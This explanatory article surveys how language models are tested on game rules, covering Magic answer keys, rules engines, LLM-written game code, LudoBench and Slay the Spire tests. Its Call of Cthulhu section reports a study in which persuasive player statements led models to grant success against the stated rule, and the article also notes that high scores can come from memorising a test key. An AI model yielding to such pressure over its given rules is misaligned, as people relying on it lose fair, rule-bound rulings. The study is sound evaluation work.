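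The rules for a more common situation changed in 2024. Ana attacks with a 4/4 creature, and Ben blocks it with two Hill Giants, which are 3/3. Ana wants to deal 2 damage to each Giant, then kill both with a spell that deals 1 damage to every creature. The old rules prevented this because she had to put the blockers in order and assign 3 damage to the first before assigning any to the second. Wizards of the Coast removed this ordering with the *Foundations* set, so she can now split the damage evenly. *Recent (and Minor) Rules and Wording Changes* (2026) quotes the release notes that announced the change.

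In Yu-Gi-Oh!, the right answer has sometimes depended on where the players were. Konami runs the game separately in Japan and in Western countries, and for a time the two versions had different rules about who acts first after a summon. Under the older rule, a player who summoned a monster with an effect usable in the main phase could activate that effect before the opponent could respond to the summon. The Japanese game dropped this rule in 2011, so an opponent there could remove the monster with a trap before its owner used the effect. The Western game kept the older rule for some time afterwards.

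Each answer in a key therefore needs a date, a rules version and, for some games, a region. The most useful record also contains the card texts and the full wording of each cited rule. A rule number isn't enough because numbers change, as those of the sublayers for power and toughness did in 2020. When a new edition appears, a program can compare the saved wording with the new text and flag the questions whose rules have changed. This comparison would miss cases in which a new rule elsewhere changes the answer, so a person still has to read the list of additions.

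### What wrong answers do to a score

If each question has one correct answer and 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, because its correct answers to those questions don't match the key.

For a model that makes mistakes, let *a* be its true accuracy, *e* the share of wrong answers in the key, and *m* the chance that a mistaken model gives the same wrong answer as a mistaken key. If the model's errors are unrelated to the key's, then:

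score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*em*

On yes-or-no questions, *m* is 1 because there is only one wrong answer. A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 90.5%. Errors in the answer key lower both scores and narrow the gap between the models from 5 points to 4.5.

In practice, the model's errors may well be related to those in the answer key. If a popular misunderstanding appears in both the key and the training data, the model gets credit for repeating it. A score of 99% on a test where 5% of the key's answers are wrong would be suspicious, since the model could only have reached it by agreeing with most of those wrong answers, perhaps because it had memorised the key.

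Chance also makes a score uncertain, because a test includes only some of the possible questions. If a model answers 90% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 200, or about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4 points either way, so the result is consistent with a true accuracy from 86% to 94%. On the 110 questions in the five judge quizzes, the same score would have a margin of nearly 6 points.

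Adding questions reduces this margin but doesn't correct errors in the answer key. At 90% accuracy, the 4,001 test questions in MTG-Eval would give a margin of less than 1 point. If 5% of the key's answers were wrong, however, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 95%. A small test with a carefully checked key can therefore be more informative than a large one with an unchecked key.

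A tester can estimate the answer key's error rate by having an expert check a random sample. If the expert finds no errors in 100 answers, the rate in the whole key is probably below 3%. It also helps to check the questions on which several strong models give the same answer but the key gives a different one. This can uncover many errors with little work, but it misses any mistake the models share with the key, so it can't replace the random sample.

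### The publisher's plan for an AI assistant

On October 7, 2025, Wizards of the Coast filed a patent application (US-20260045140-A1) for an AI-based gameplay assistant that answers rules questions, according to Draftsim. The application became public on February 12, 2026. A player sends a question, and the program works out an answer and gives it a confidence score. Depending on the score, it either delivers a ruling or asks for more details.

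A drawing in the application shows the assistant on a smartphone, answering a question about Tom Bombadil and Elspeth Conquers Death. Elspeth Conquers Death is a Saga, an enchantment whose effects happen in numbered chapters, and its last chapter can return a creature from the graveyard. Tom Bombadil has an ability that triggers when the last chapter of a Saga resolves. If that chapter returns him, the player has to know whether he arrives in time for his ability to trigger. The company evidently thinks a program can answer questions this difficult about how two cards interact.

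Draftsim finds the idea plausible because Arena already carries out such interactions correctly, and putting the result into words seems easy by comparison. But Arena always has the complete position, whereas the assistant would have only what the player mentioned. Draftsim, too, expects the player's phrasing to be the main difficulty. Letting the assistant ask for details addresses this problem. A test could measure a model's ability to do so by including questions with a missing fact and giving credit only if the model asks for it.

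The application is evidence of what the publisher thinks it could automate, but it doesn't show that the assistant works. Companies often seek patents on products they never release. The assistant also wouldn't contradict the company's public position on AI. Wizards of the Coast's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Magic* bars artists and writers from using generative tools in final Magic products, which is a different use.

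### Who owns the rules

The law treats a game's rules differently from the words that express them. *Protection v. Play* (2026) explains that the rules are generally not patentable under US law because they count as an abstract idea. Copyright doesn't protect game mechanics either. A judge confirmed this when dismissing the card company Upper Deck's lawsuit over Disney Lorcana, a card game from Ravensburger, according to Laughing Place's *Disney Lorcana Creator Emerges Victorious as Lawsuit Dismissed*.

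A notice from TCG Machines describes card images, mana symbols and Oracle text as copyright of Wizards of the Coast. A tester can explain in their own words how Blood Moon works, but publishing thousands of card texts word for word is legally riskier. MTG-Eval publishes card texts under Wizards' Fan Content Policy, with a notice that Wizards has not approved or endorsed it. The same policy might not cover a paid product.

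A cautious tester could publish the questions with card names and a date, and let each user retrieve the texts from Gatherer. But Gatherer displays the current wording, so last year's questions could be paired with this year's wording. The tester could also write new cards that use the same mechanics. The tester would then own the card texts, but no publisher has ruled on them, so the answers have to come from experts or a rules engine.

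## Turning rulebooks into formal languages and code

Before a rules engine can answer questions, someone has to translate the rulebook into a form a computer can run. The translator has to state many things that the rulebook leaves implicit. For example, when a tic-tac-toe rule lets a player put an X in an empty square, human readers assume that the other eight squares stay the same, but a program needs an instruction to keep them unchanged.

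### The Game Description Language

Researchers at Stanford University designed the Game Description Language (GDL) for competitions in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it without human help. A GDL description is a list of facts and logical rules. The writer can choose most names, but a few keywords have fixed meanings.

| Keyword | What it states | Example from tic-tac-toe |
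|---|---|---|
| role | Who the players are | X and O |
| init | What holds at the start | All nine squares are blank and X moves first |
| true | What holds now | The centre is blank |
| legal | What a player may do now | X may mark the centre |
| does | What a player chooses to do | X marks the centre |
| next | What will hold after the move | The centre contains an X |
| terminal | When the game is over | Someone has a line, or no square is blank |
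| goal | What a result is worth, from 0 to 100 | 100 for a line, 50 for a draw |

The rule for legal moves in tic-tac-toe takes three lines:

```
(<= (legal ?who (mark ?row ?col))
    (true (cell ?row ?col blank))
    (true (control ?who)))
```

The arrow means "if", and words with a question mark are variables, which keep the same value throughout a rule. The rule lets a player mark a square (first line) if the square is blank (second line) and it is that player's turn (third line). To list the legal moves, a program tries every combination of values for the variables. At the start, all nine squares are blank and it is X's turn, so the rule gives X nine legal moves and O none. GDL requires every player to move at every step, so another rule lets O do nothing while waiting.

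A GDL description of tic-tac-toe has no rule forbidding O from marking a square on X's turn. It doesn't need one because GDL makes the closed-world assumption, which treats anything that a program can't derive from the description as false. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) explains that this assumption also applies to the next position. After each move, the program discards the old position and keeps only the facts that a "next" rule derives again.

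Suppose the author forgets the rule that unmarked squares stay blank. After X marks the centre, the new position contains an X there but no facts about the other eight squares. No square is listed as blank, so the game ends in a draw after one move. Each rule in the description looks sensible, and the mistake only becomes obvious when someone runs the description.

The original GDL can't express chance or hidden information. A later version adds two keywords, "random" for a player who moves at random and "sees" for what a player can observe. Magic would need both because libraries are shuffled and hands are hidden. GDL also requires a finite number of positions, so a GDL version of Magic would have to cap the number of tokens, which Magic's rules leave unlimited.

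For games that do fit, a simulator can compute the exact next position, so a tester can check a model's answers without human judgement. Świechowski and colleagues tested four language models this way on 35 games, with both the original names and meaningless ones. With the original names, the best model got the whole next position right about 96% of the time.

GDL has no built-in concept of a board or a line, so tic-tac-toe needs separate rules for rows, columns and diagonals. Ludii, a newer system first aimed at reconstructing ancient games, has built-in terms for these concepts, so an author can specify a line of three directly. This makes most descriptions much shorter, but the language takes longer to learn and unusual rules can still be awkward to express. *Boardwalk* (Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, a game on nine small boards, whose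 Ludii description needs nine levels of nested tests to check whether a move is legal.

### Magic engines built by hand

Magic engines are large programs written in ordinary programming languages. XMage, a free engine written mainly in Java, enforces the rules for more than 32,000 different cards. In its test mode, a user can set up a position. For example, a tester could put Urborg, Blood Moon and a Plains on the battlefield in the right order and see which colours of mana the Plains can produce.

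Engines save work by reusing code for common effects. Lightning Bolt needs code that deals damage to a target, with the amount set to 3, and many other cards can use the same code. A card that does something new may need new code, and sometimes a change to the engine's core. Supporting Kira Nerys, Firebrand, the card behind rule 508.4e, probably means changing the combat code, which thousands of other cards depend on.

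A smaller engine, mage-go (2026), avoids much of this work by covering only two-player games and roughly the first decade of cards. It leaves out planeswalkers, energy and Sagas, so it couldn't answer the question about Tom Bombadil and Elspeth Conquers Death.

Wizards of the Coast built Magic Arena around an engine meant to handle future rules as well as current ones, with support for rules specific to each card. Players receive priority many times in a turn, and to speed up play, Arena uses this card-specific support to decide when to stop and let someone respond. A record of an Arena game may therefore omit many moments when a player could legally have acted. Some Arena cards exist only online, and others are altered versions of paper cards, so a tester who takes an answer from Arena should first check that the card has the same text on paper.

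Researchers can also connect language models directly to an engine. Mage-Bench lets four models play Commander, a multiplayer form of Magic, on an unmodified XMage server. The server lists the available actions and enforces the rules, so the models don't have to work out which moves are legal.

An engine this large is bound to contain bugs. In April 2024, XMage had 1,287 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software. That total probably includes feature requests as well as bug reports, so it doesn't measure how many cards work incorrectly.

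Even a low error rate matters when many cards are in play. Suppose one card in a thousand is faulty, independently of the others. A question about two cards has a 0.2% chance of involving a faulty one. A four-player game with 250 different cards in the decks has a 1 − 0.999^250 chance, or about 22%, of including at least one. The faulty card may never come up, but an engine's answer to a short question is still much more likely to be correct than its record of a whole game.

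### Language models as translators

Building an engine by hand takes years, so researchers have started using language models to write one from the rules. This also tests how well the model understands the rules, because its interpretation is written out in code that others can check position by position.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the English rules of a game and records of five games played with random moves. The model wrote a Python program, called a code world model, with a fixed set of functions that other software can call. These functions list the legal moves, compute the next state, work out what each player can see, give the probabilities of chance events, detect the end of the game and assign the scores.

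The researchers then turned every step of the recorded games into tests. If the program crashed, predicted the wrong state or got a legal move wrong, the model received the error message and wrote a new version. The model kept revising until the program passed every test or it had used up its 500 attempts. The researchers kept several versions and usually had the model revise those that passed the most tests, but sometimes had it return to one it had rarely tried to improve.

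They ran this process on ten games, four of them new. To choose moves, they combined each program with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of a game and favours moves that lead to good results. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw. Each game was played 100 times, and the code world model moved first. Accuracy is the share of tests passed on game steps the model had not seen while writing the program.

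| Game | Accuracy | Wins | Wins by forfeit | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 89 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Small chess (new) | 100% | 100 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 91 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Hand of War (new) | 98.1% | 35 | 16 | 56 | 9 |

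Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their method matches or beats direct play in nine of the ten games, but some of its wins came from forfeits. A player forfeited by failing to give a valid move in time, and the software didn't show players which moves were legal. Gemini forfeited every game of backgammon and nearly every game of small chess, so those wins mostly show that Gemini struggled to produce valid moves. The results in Connect Four and larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence of stronger play, since almost none of those wins came from forfeits.

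Gin rummy is the clearest case in which winning is weak evidence that the program is correct. The program was still only 75% accurate on new steps after 500 attempts according to the results table, or 79% according to the text. It still won almost every game against Gemini, which forfeited at least 99 of 100 games in each seat. The program itself forfeited 94% of its games against an opponent that used the correct code. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the scoring causes the difficulty, because it takes several steps that depend on one another. Magic has many procedures of this kind.

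Becker and colleagues renamed six well-known games and six obscure ones, along with their pieces, to make the games harder for models to recall. Tic-tac-toe became "Peridot", with the marks A and V. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o each had to program every game in three ways: freely, within a supplied framework called Boardwalk, and by adapting their free version to that framework.

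The researchers found no errors in 42 (38.9%) of the resulting 108 programs, while 26 (24.1%) were unplayable. Claude did best, with 20 correct programs out of 36 and none unplayable. The models got 19 of the 36 free versions right, but only 10 of those written directly for the framework. Low scores on such tasks may therefore partly reflect trouble with the interface rather than the rules.

The most common errors concerned which moves were legal and when the game ended or who won. No model wrote a correct version of Nine Men's Morris, even though it is well known, while the obscure Domineering was among the easiest games. But the researchers checked each program by playing one or more ordinary rounds by hand, so they could easily have missed errors in rules that rarely apply.

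The task is much harder for smaller models. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. They first trained it on correct programs for 23 games, then used reinforcement learning, with higher rewards when the programs it wrote passed more checks. They tested it on seven other games.

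The four levels of checks tested whether the code had the required functions, behaved consistently over 100 random games, gave the right results in about five scenarios based on the rules, and handled hidden information properly. Training raised the average score on the scenarios from 8.5% to 14.4%, still well below the 33.8% scored by GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024.

For a new game called Converge, the trained model's programs passed 91% of the checks on code structure and 82% of those on consistency, but none of the scenarios. The code could run smoothly and still implement the wrong game. However, a language model wrote the scenarios, and Serapio and colleagues acknowledge that these may be incorrect or incomplete.

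### A verified program that loses

A program can also pass every check against the true game and still be wrong about something important. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) showed this with Lehrach and colleagues' small chess game, which is played on a 5×5 board and won by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals survive for 100 moves, counting both players' moves.

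Random players usually lose a general long before then, so the tiebreak decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (about 2.5%). Players that plan ahead protect their generals better, and 28% to 43% of their games reached the limit, depending on the measurement.

Suppose a program leaves out the tiebreak and treats the games it would have decided as draws. A tester compares the program with the true game on 40 random games and accepts it if every step matches. There is about a 36% chance that the tiebreak decides none of the 40 games, in which case the program passes.

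To measure the harm, Aguilar Martín wrote a copy of the game by hand with only the tiebreak missing. Two players used the same search method with the same number of simulations, but one planned with the complete rules and the other with the faulty copy. The player with the faulty copy scored 0.404 per game, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 0.495 when both players had the complete rules. Each result comes from 2,400 games, and the difference of 0.091 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.065 to 0.117. The faulty copy was correct in more than 98% of the positions its search visited, so checking a sample of those positions could also make it look nearly perfect.

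The same thing happened when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the programs. It received the rules without the tiebreak and wrote 20 programs, of which nine passed the check. In all nine cases, the sample contained no game that the tiebreak decided. These programs scored only 0.345, perhaps because they had other small faults. When the model received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471, close to an even result.

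The expected harm from a missing rule follows a short formula. Let rarity be the chance that the rule affects a random game, and let *N* be the number of random games in the check. One game misses the rule with probability 1 − rarity, so *N* independent games all miss it with probability (1 − rarity)^*N*. Multiplying this by the play cost, the average loss in score when the rule is missing, gives:

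danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^*N*

With a rarity of 2.5% and a play cost of 0.091, the results are:

- For *N* = 20, danger = 0.091 × 0.975^20 = 0.091 × 0.603, or about 0.055.
- For *N* = 100, danger = 0.091 × 0.975^100 = 0.091 × 0.080, or about 0.007.

A check of 20 games has a 60% chance of missing the rule, and a check of 100 games has an 8% chance. Reducing the chance to 1% takes 182 games. The danger is an average over many checks. Any single program either fails the check or passes and loses the full 0.091 per game.

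The probability of missing the rule is exact if the games are independent, but how much missing it hurts play must be measured and depends on the game and the players. The formula also assumes that a program will contain the correct rule whenever the rule appears in the sample. Aguilar Martín found this assumption far too optimistic. In 120 attempts with two sizes of GPT-5.4 and up to 200 games in the first sample, neither model inferred the tiebreak from examples.

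This was partly a flaw in the experiment, because the error messages didn't show the correct results. Aguilar Martín fixed the messages and ran 12 more attempts. The model still never added the tiebreak, although it corrected almost everything else in nine of them. But when the written rules included the tiebreak, the model coded it correctly on the first try. These models were evidently much better at translating a stated rule than at inferring a missing one, though the result covers only one rule and one model family.

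### Using an engine as an answer key for Magic

A tester can check every position in a small enough game. Aguilar Martín compared a generated tic-tac-toe program with the true game in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play. Magic has no limit on the number of positions, so testers can check only a sample.

Random games would make a poor sample. If a rule matters in one random game in 10,000, a tester needs about 46,000 games for a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers also have no perfect software version of Magic to compare the results with. The closest substitutes are the publisher's own programs, which have bugs too.

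Rare rules matter even more in tests of rule comprehension, because testers look for hard cases. The dependency rule behind the Blood Moon question seldom matters in ordinary games but could easily appear in a tenth of the questions on a difficult test. The same formula applies, with the share of questions that depend on the rule in place of the play cost. Suppose that share is 10%, the engine omits the rule, and the rule affects one random game in 1,000. A tester who checks the engine on 1,000 random games has about a 37% chance of missing the omission. Missing it would make up to 10% of the answer key wrong, so the average error is up to 3.7% of the key.

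Choosing test cases deliberately is much more efficient. In another experiment, Aguilar Martín built a game with hidden information and a program that made wrong inferences about it. The program passed a check with 2,000 random games but lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent player exposed the error. For Magic, testers could use records of tournament games, the worked examples in the Comprehensive Rules and the judge quizzes, which focus on the newest mechanics. They would also have to repeat these checks after each update, since code for a new card can break an old one.

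A tester can also run the same question through two engines and send any disagreement to a judge. This works best if different people wrote the engines from the rules. Mage-go, for example, takes its general approach from XMage but is a new implementation, so a coding error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Their programmers could still misread a rule in the same way, as two judges can, so a judge should also check some of the hard questions on which the engines agree.

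## How well models answer questions about rules

No published benchmark appears to measure how well current language models answer questions about official Magic rulings. The direct evidence on rule comprehension comes from five board games, a digital card game and a role-playing game. Many of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher, so the experiments are more useful for finding out where wrong answers come from than for estimating how accurate current models are.

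### Five board games

*LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) introduces LudoBench, a set of 638 questions about situations in five board games of very different complexity. For each question, the model receives pictures of a game in progress and, in most runs, the rulebook.

| Game | Rulebook pages | Separate rules (rough count) | Players' difficulty rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
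| Kingdomino | 4 | 35 | 1.2 |
| Carcassonne | 8 | 39 | 1.9 |
| Catan | 16 | 44 | 2.3 |
| Res Arcana | 12 | 112 | 2.6 |
| Pax Renaissance (second edition) | 44 | 247 | 4.6 |

The questions come in three tiers, which Kingdomino illustrates. Players build a kingdom from dominoes whose squares show terrain, such as forest or lake, and sometimes crowns. Connected squares of the same terrain form a territory, which scores its number of squares times its number of crowns.

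- Tier 1 (200 questions) only requires looking at the picture, for example to count the crowns.
- Tier 2 (200 questions) also requires the rules, for example to work out the kingdom's score.
- Tier 3 (238 questions) asks for the best result within a few moves, for example which new domino would add the most points.

The researchers left out chance and hidden information, specified how opponents would behave where this mattered, and made sure each question had exactly one answer. Two experts wrote the questions and a first set of answers. Three students who play board games as a hobby then answered the questions independently with the rulebook at hand, and the team discussed every disagreement until it settled on a final answer. The table shows how often each group's original answers matched the final ones, next to the average for nine models.

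| Tier | Experts | Hobbyists | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: looking | 98.3% | 96.7% | about 63% |
| 2: using the rules | 97.4% | 89.1% | about 36% |
| 3: finding the best result | 87.2% | 82.2% | about 8% |

The discussions changed 12.8% of the experts' answers in tier 3, so an answer key written by the experts alone would have been wrong on about one question in eight. The final key may still contain errors, because the team discussed only the questions on which an expert and a hobbyist disagreed.

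The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the hobbyists always had the rulebook and the models' averages include runs without it. But a text version of the rulebook raised a model's overall accuracy by at most 7 points. Tier 1 doesn't require the rules, so if the rulebook made no difference there, the gain in the other two tiers was at most about 10 points, which would close only a small part of the gap between models and people.

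Tier 2 most closely matches rule comprehension as defined here. Tier 3 also requires the model to search for the best move. Its answers often consist of several values, such as the old score, the new score and the chosen domino, and the model gets credit only if all of them are right.

Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest model overall and the only one to exceed 20% in tier 3 on any combination of game and rulebook format. OpenAI's o3 had the best tier 2 result, 75% on Kingdomino. That figure comes from only 40 questions, so its 95% margin of error is about 13 points.

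The newest of the nine models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025. Scores for later models need some caution because those models may have seen the questions and solutions in training. The questions have been on Hugging Face since about March 2026 as LAUNCH Lab's *LudoBench*, and Peper and colleagues run a public website that shows the solutions.

### Misread boards and misapplied rules

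A model can get a tier 2 or tier 3 question wrong by misreading the picture, misusing a rule, or both. Peper and colleagues published examples of each.

One question about Catan asks how much lumber the blue player can have by the end of a turn in which the dice show 5. The answer is 6. Blue starts with two lumber, gets one from a forest numbered 5, trades two ore for another at a harbour, and takes two more with the Year of Plenty card. Gemini 3 Pro answered 4. It misread the forest's number as 9 and the harbour's rate as three to one, so it missed one lumber from the dice and one from the trade. It stated the relevant rules correctly, and 4 would have been the right answer for the board it described.

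In a Kingdomino example, a model read the board correctly but misapplied the scoring rule. The kingdom had a territory of five grassland squares with three crowns and a single swamp square with two, so the correct score was 5 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 17. The model counted only the three grassland squares directly next to those with crowns and answered 11.

In another Kingdomino case, OpenAI's o1 made both kinds of mistake. It gave the kingdom's current score as 36 instead of 17. It then put the two halves of one domino in different parts of the kingdom, which the rules don't allow.

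Peper and colleagues always showed the position as a picture, so we can't tell from their results what share of the errors came from misreading it. If a tier 2 question can only be answered after reading the board correctly, and models read the board as reliably there as in tier 1, a rough estimate is that they used the rules correctly in about 57% (0.36 / 0.63) of the cases in which they read the board correctly. The same calculation gives about 92% for the hobbyists.

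The estimate for the models is probably too low, because tier 2 questions may require reading more of the board than tier 1 questions and the average includes runs without a rulebook. Still, the estimate suggests that vision explains only part of the gap between models and hobbyists. A tester could measure the effect of vision directly by asking the same questions with the positions described in words.

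### Finding a rule and applying it

The researchers asked each question under three conditions: without a rulebook, with the rulebook's text, and with pictures of its pages. Without a rulebook, a model can use only what it remembers about the game. All nine models did better with the text than without a rulebook. Pictures of the pages also helped the GPT models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the two older Gemini models did worse with pictures than without a rulebook.

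GPT-4.1's answer to one question about Pax Renaissance depended on whether it had the rulebook and in what form. In the question, Blue has to win in two actions, and one way to win requires more republics than each opponent and at least two more Law symbols. Without a rulebook, the model made up a condition that compared republics with theocracies. With pictures of the pages, it stated the right condition but counted a card that wasn't a republic as one, and concluded that Blue could win immediately. With the text, it found the correct solution.

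For 30 tier 2 questions about the same game, the researchers also checked whether GPT-4o found the relevant rule and whether its final answer was right.

| Rulebook | Found the rule | Right after finding it | Right without finding it | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 24 | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Text | 22 of 30 | 14 of 22 | 2 of 8 | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Pictures | 27 of 30 | 15 of 27 | 0 of 3 | 15 of 30 (50%) |

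The total score depends on three quantities. Let *f* be the share of questions for which the model finds the rule, *a* its accuracy when it does, and *g* its accuracy when it doesn't. Then:

score = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *g*

With the text rulebook, GPT-4o found the relevant rule for 73% of questions (*f*) and answered 64% of those correctly (*a*). Finding every rule but applying them no better would have raised its overall score from 53% to 64%, while answering correctly whenever it found the rule would have raised it to 80%. On these questions, better application would therefore have helped more than better search. Application here includes reading the board, and in many of the failures GPT-4o knew the rule but misread the position. In one case, it correctly stated that blue pawns on the map's borders represent concessions, but counted four when there were two.

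The drop in accuracy from 64% with text to 56% with pictures is too small to mean much with so few questions. The pictures may also have helped the model find rules for harder questions, which would lower *a* even if the model applied any given rule as well as it did with text.

The format of the rulebook also affects how well models answer. A text version loses the icons. One question asks for the name of a symbol on a card, and the rulebook explains the symbols only in pictures. With the text version, GPT-4o guessed "Law" when the answer was "Patron". The text did not contain the answer, so testers who use a text rulebook should remove such questions or describe the icons in words.

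Giving a model the rulebook can cause new mistakes. One model, asked to count the empty squares in a Kingdomino kingdom, answered 9 instead of 6 because it misplaced the kingdom's boundary. Peper and colleagues suspect that an optional rule, which rewards a castle at the centre, misled it. They also found that models given pictures of the rulebook sometimes copied a worked example that resembled the position in the question.

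### Card combinations in Slay the Spire

*Rule Synergy Analysis using LLMs* (Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead, 2025) avoids the problem of vision by using card texts from Slay the Spire, a single-player digital card game. The researchers gave models the texts of two cards and asked whether playing one and later the other has a better effect than the two cards have separately, a worse one, or the same.

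In a positive pair, the first card makes the second stronger. For example, the first card might give the player 5 Block, which absorbs damage, and the second might deal damage equal to the player's Block. An example of a negative pair is a card that prevents the next damage to the player, followed by one that takes less energy to play each time the player loses health. The first card prevents that reduction in energy.

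The dataset contains all 5,625 ordered pairs from a set of 75 cards, including each card paired with itself. The researchers explained the game in the prompt and included eight worked examples. They also replaced the cards' names with numbers, which made it harder for models to rely on what they remembered about particular cards. GPT-4o performed best of the five models.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
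|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 947 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Neutral | 4,553 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Negative | 125 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Precision is the share of the model's answers of one type that were right. Recall is the share of the pairs of that type that it found. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These figures mean that GPT-4o found about 39 of the 125 negative pairs but answered "negative" for roughly 350 pairs. No other model had an F1 above 0.17 on negative pairs.

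GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 81%, but a program that always answers "neutral" would do equally well because 81% of the pairs are neutral. The average F1 across the three types is more informative. GPT-4o scored 0.56, and that program would score about 0.30.

Bateni and colleagues read GPT-4o's explanations and sorted its mistakes into types. Three of these concern the rules most directly:

- In timing errors, the model got the order of events wrong. It might let a card that increases future damage strengthen an attack that had already happened. It also misjudged delays. The card Demon Form makes attacks stronger every turn, so it works well with almost any attack, but the model often called such pairs negative because the player has to wait for the benefit.

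- In game state errors, the model imagined an unusually good or bad situation and attributed its effects to the two cards.

- In rule errors, the model broke a general rule of the game, for instance by treating a card as still in the player's hand after the player had used it. The researchers added explanations of such rules to the prompt, but these errors remained common.

The model also sometimes changed a card's wording slightly when it repeated the text, and even a small change could alter the card's effect. Evidently, a model given the right text does not always reason from it. Asking the model to copy both texts word for word before reasoning about them reduced this problem.

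Training the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 160 worked answers raised its average F1 only modestly, from 0.47 to 0.51, and its F1 on negative pairs fell from 0.16 to 0.13.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 or earlier. The answer key is also less certain than one for a typical rules question, because deciding whether an effect is an advantage requires some strategic judgement as well as knowledge of the rules. Bateni and colleagues describe a pair in which the first card shuffles a useless card into the deck and the second draws three cards. The useless card makes the draw worse, but drawing more cards makes the useless card less harmful, so a sensible reader could call the pair negative or positive.

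### When to roll the dice in Call of Cthulhu

The most recent evidence comes from Call of Cthulhu, a role-playing game about investigating supernatural horrors. The referee, called the Keeper, decides when a player has to roll dice to see if an action succeeds. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on this decision, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

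The prompt included the rule, which calls for a roll only if the facts of the situation imply meaningful risk or difficulty. It also described those facts and told the model to treat them as objective reality. The player's statement came in four versions, one neutral and three arguing for success.

| Version | What the player does | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | States the action | 3.63% |
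| Omission | Plays down the danger | 6.78% |
| Authority | Claims to be an expert | 9.58% |
| Pseudo-logic | Gives an irrelevant reason why it will work | 17.05% |

The neutral version measures rule comprehension. It used one short rule and no pictures, and most of the models were newer than those in LudoBench. The average model answered more than 96% of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 5's error rate was 0.87%, and GPT-5.5's was 2.69%.

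The other three versions mainly test whether models follow the rule, since the facts and the rule stay the same and only the player's persuasion changes. When the player used pseudo-logic, the error rate rose to 9.42% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 19.53% for GPT-5.5. For the older GPT-5.4, it rose from 8.33% to 43.14%. Nearly all the mistakes favoured the player, with models granting success when they should have called for a roll. A tester who used only neutral wording would have missed most of these errors.

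About 86% of the situations require a roll, so a program that always called for one would be wrong 14.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 did worse, with an error rate of 18.2% across all four versions.

Chen and colleagues tried to limit disputes about the right answer by keeping only situations on which several reviewers agreed and leaving out social skills such as persuasion, where Keepers differ most. But language models wrote the situations, and some were clearly harder than others. With neutral wording, models wrongly waived a required roll in 6.71% of the risky situations written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 0.34% of those written by GPT-5.4. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous situations or labels may explain some of the errors.

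The main question is also narrow, because it covers only whether a rule applies. RuleBench, an earlier benchmark that Chen and colleagues cite, separates failures to notice that a rule applies from failures to apply it correctly. The Call of Cthulhu test measures a little of the second kind, because models must also name the skill the player should roll for. When models correctly called for a roll, they named the wrong skill 5.64% of the time. A hard Magic question may require several rules from different parts of the book, and a high score on one short rule is weak evidence that a model can combine them.

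### The gap for official rulings

Some tests of current models on Magic don't measure how well they answer questions about rules. mage-bench, described in its *About the Project* page, has models play inside XMage, an engine that already enforces the rules. *MTG Bench* has models carry out turns themselves without an engine, which tests how well they execute the rules. MTG-Eval, from jakeboggs, does ask about rulings, but its answer key contains errors. The judge quizzes are better material, though they are small. Magic Judges published the one on the Ninja Turtles set on March 4, 2026, so its questions are new to any model whose training data ends before then.

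There also seems to be no scored test of current models on official rulings for Yu-Gi-Oh!, the miniatures game Warhammer or Dungeons & Dragons. *DungeonBench* (Ismayilov, Kara and Oktay, 2026) covers a large part of the Dungeons & Dragons combat rules, including 229 spells and 275 items. But its program lists the legal options and works out the results, so a model only has to choose well. It also leaves out effects that depend on a referee's decision, such as illusions whose value depends on what a creature believes. This makes sense for a test of tactics but excludes many of the questions players ask a referee.

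Indirect evidence suggests that the best current models handle complicated written rules much better than the LudoBench scores imply. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models play an obscure board game that consists almost entirely of cards, so vision matters little. The models can consult the full rulebook, a glossary and the text of each card. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have on average scored above the median human player, and models have occasionally matched the best players.

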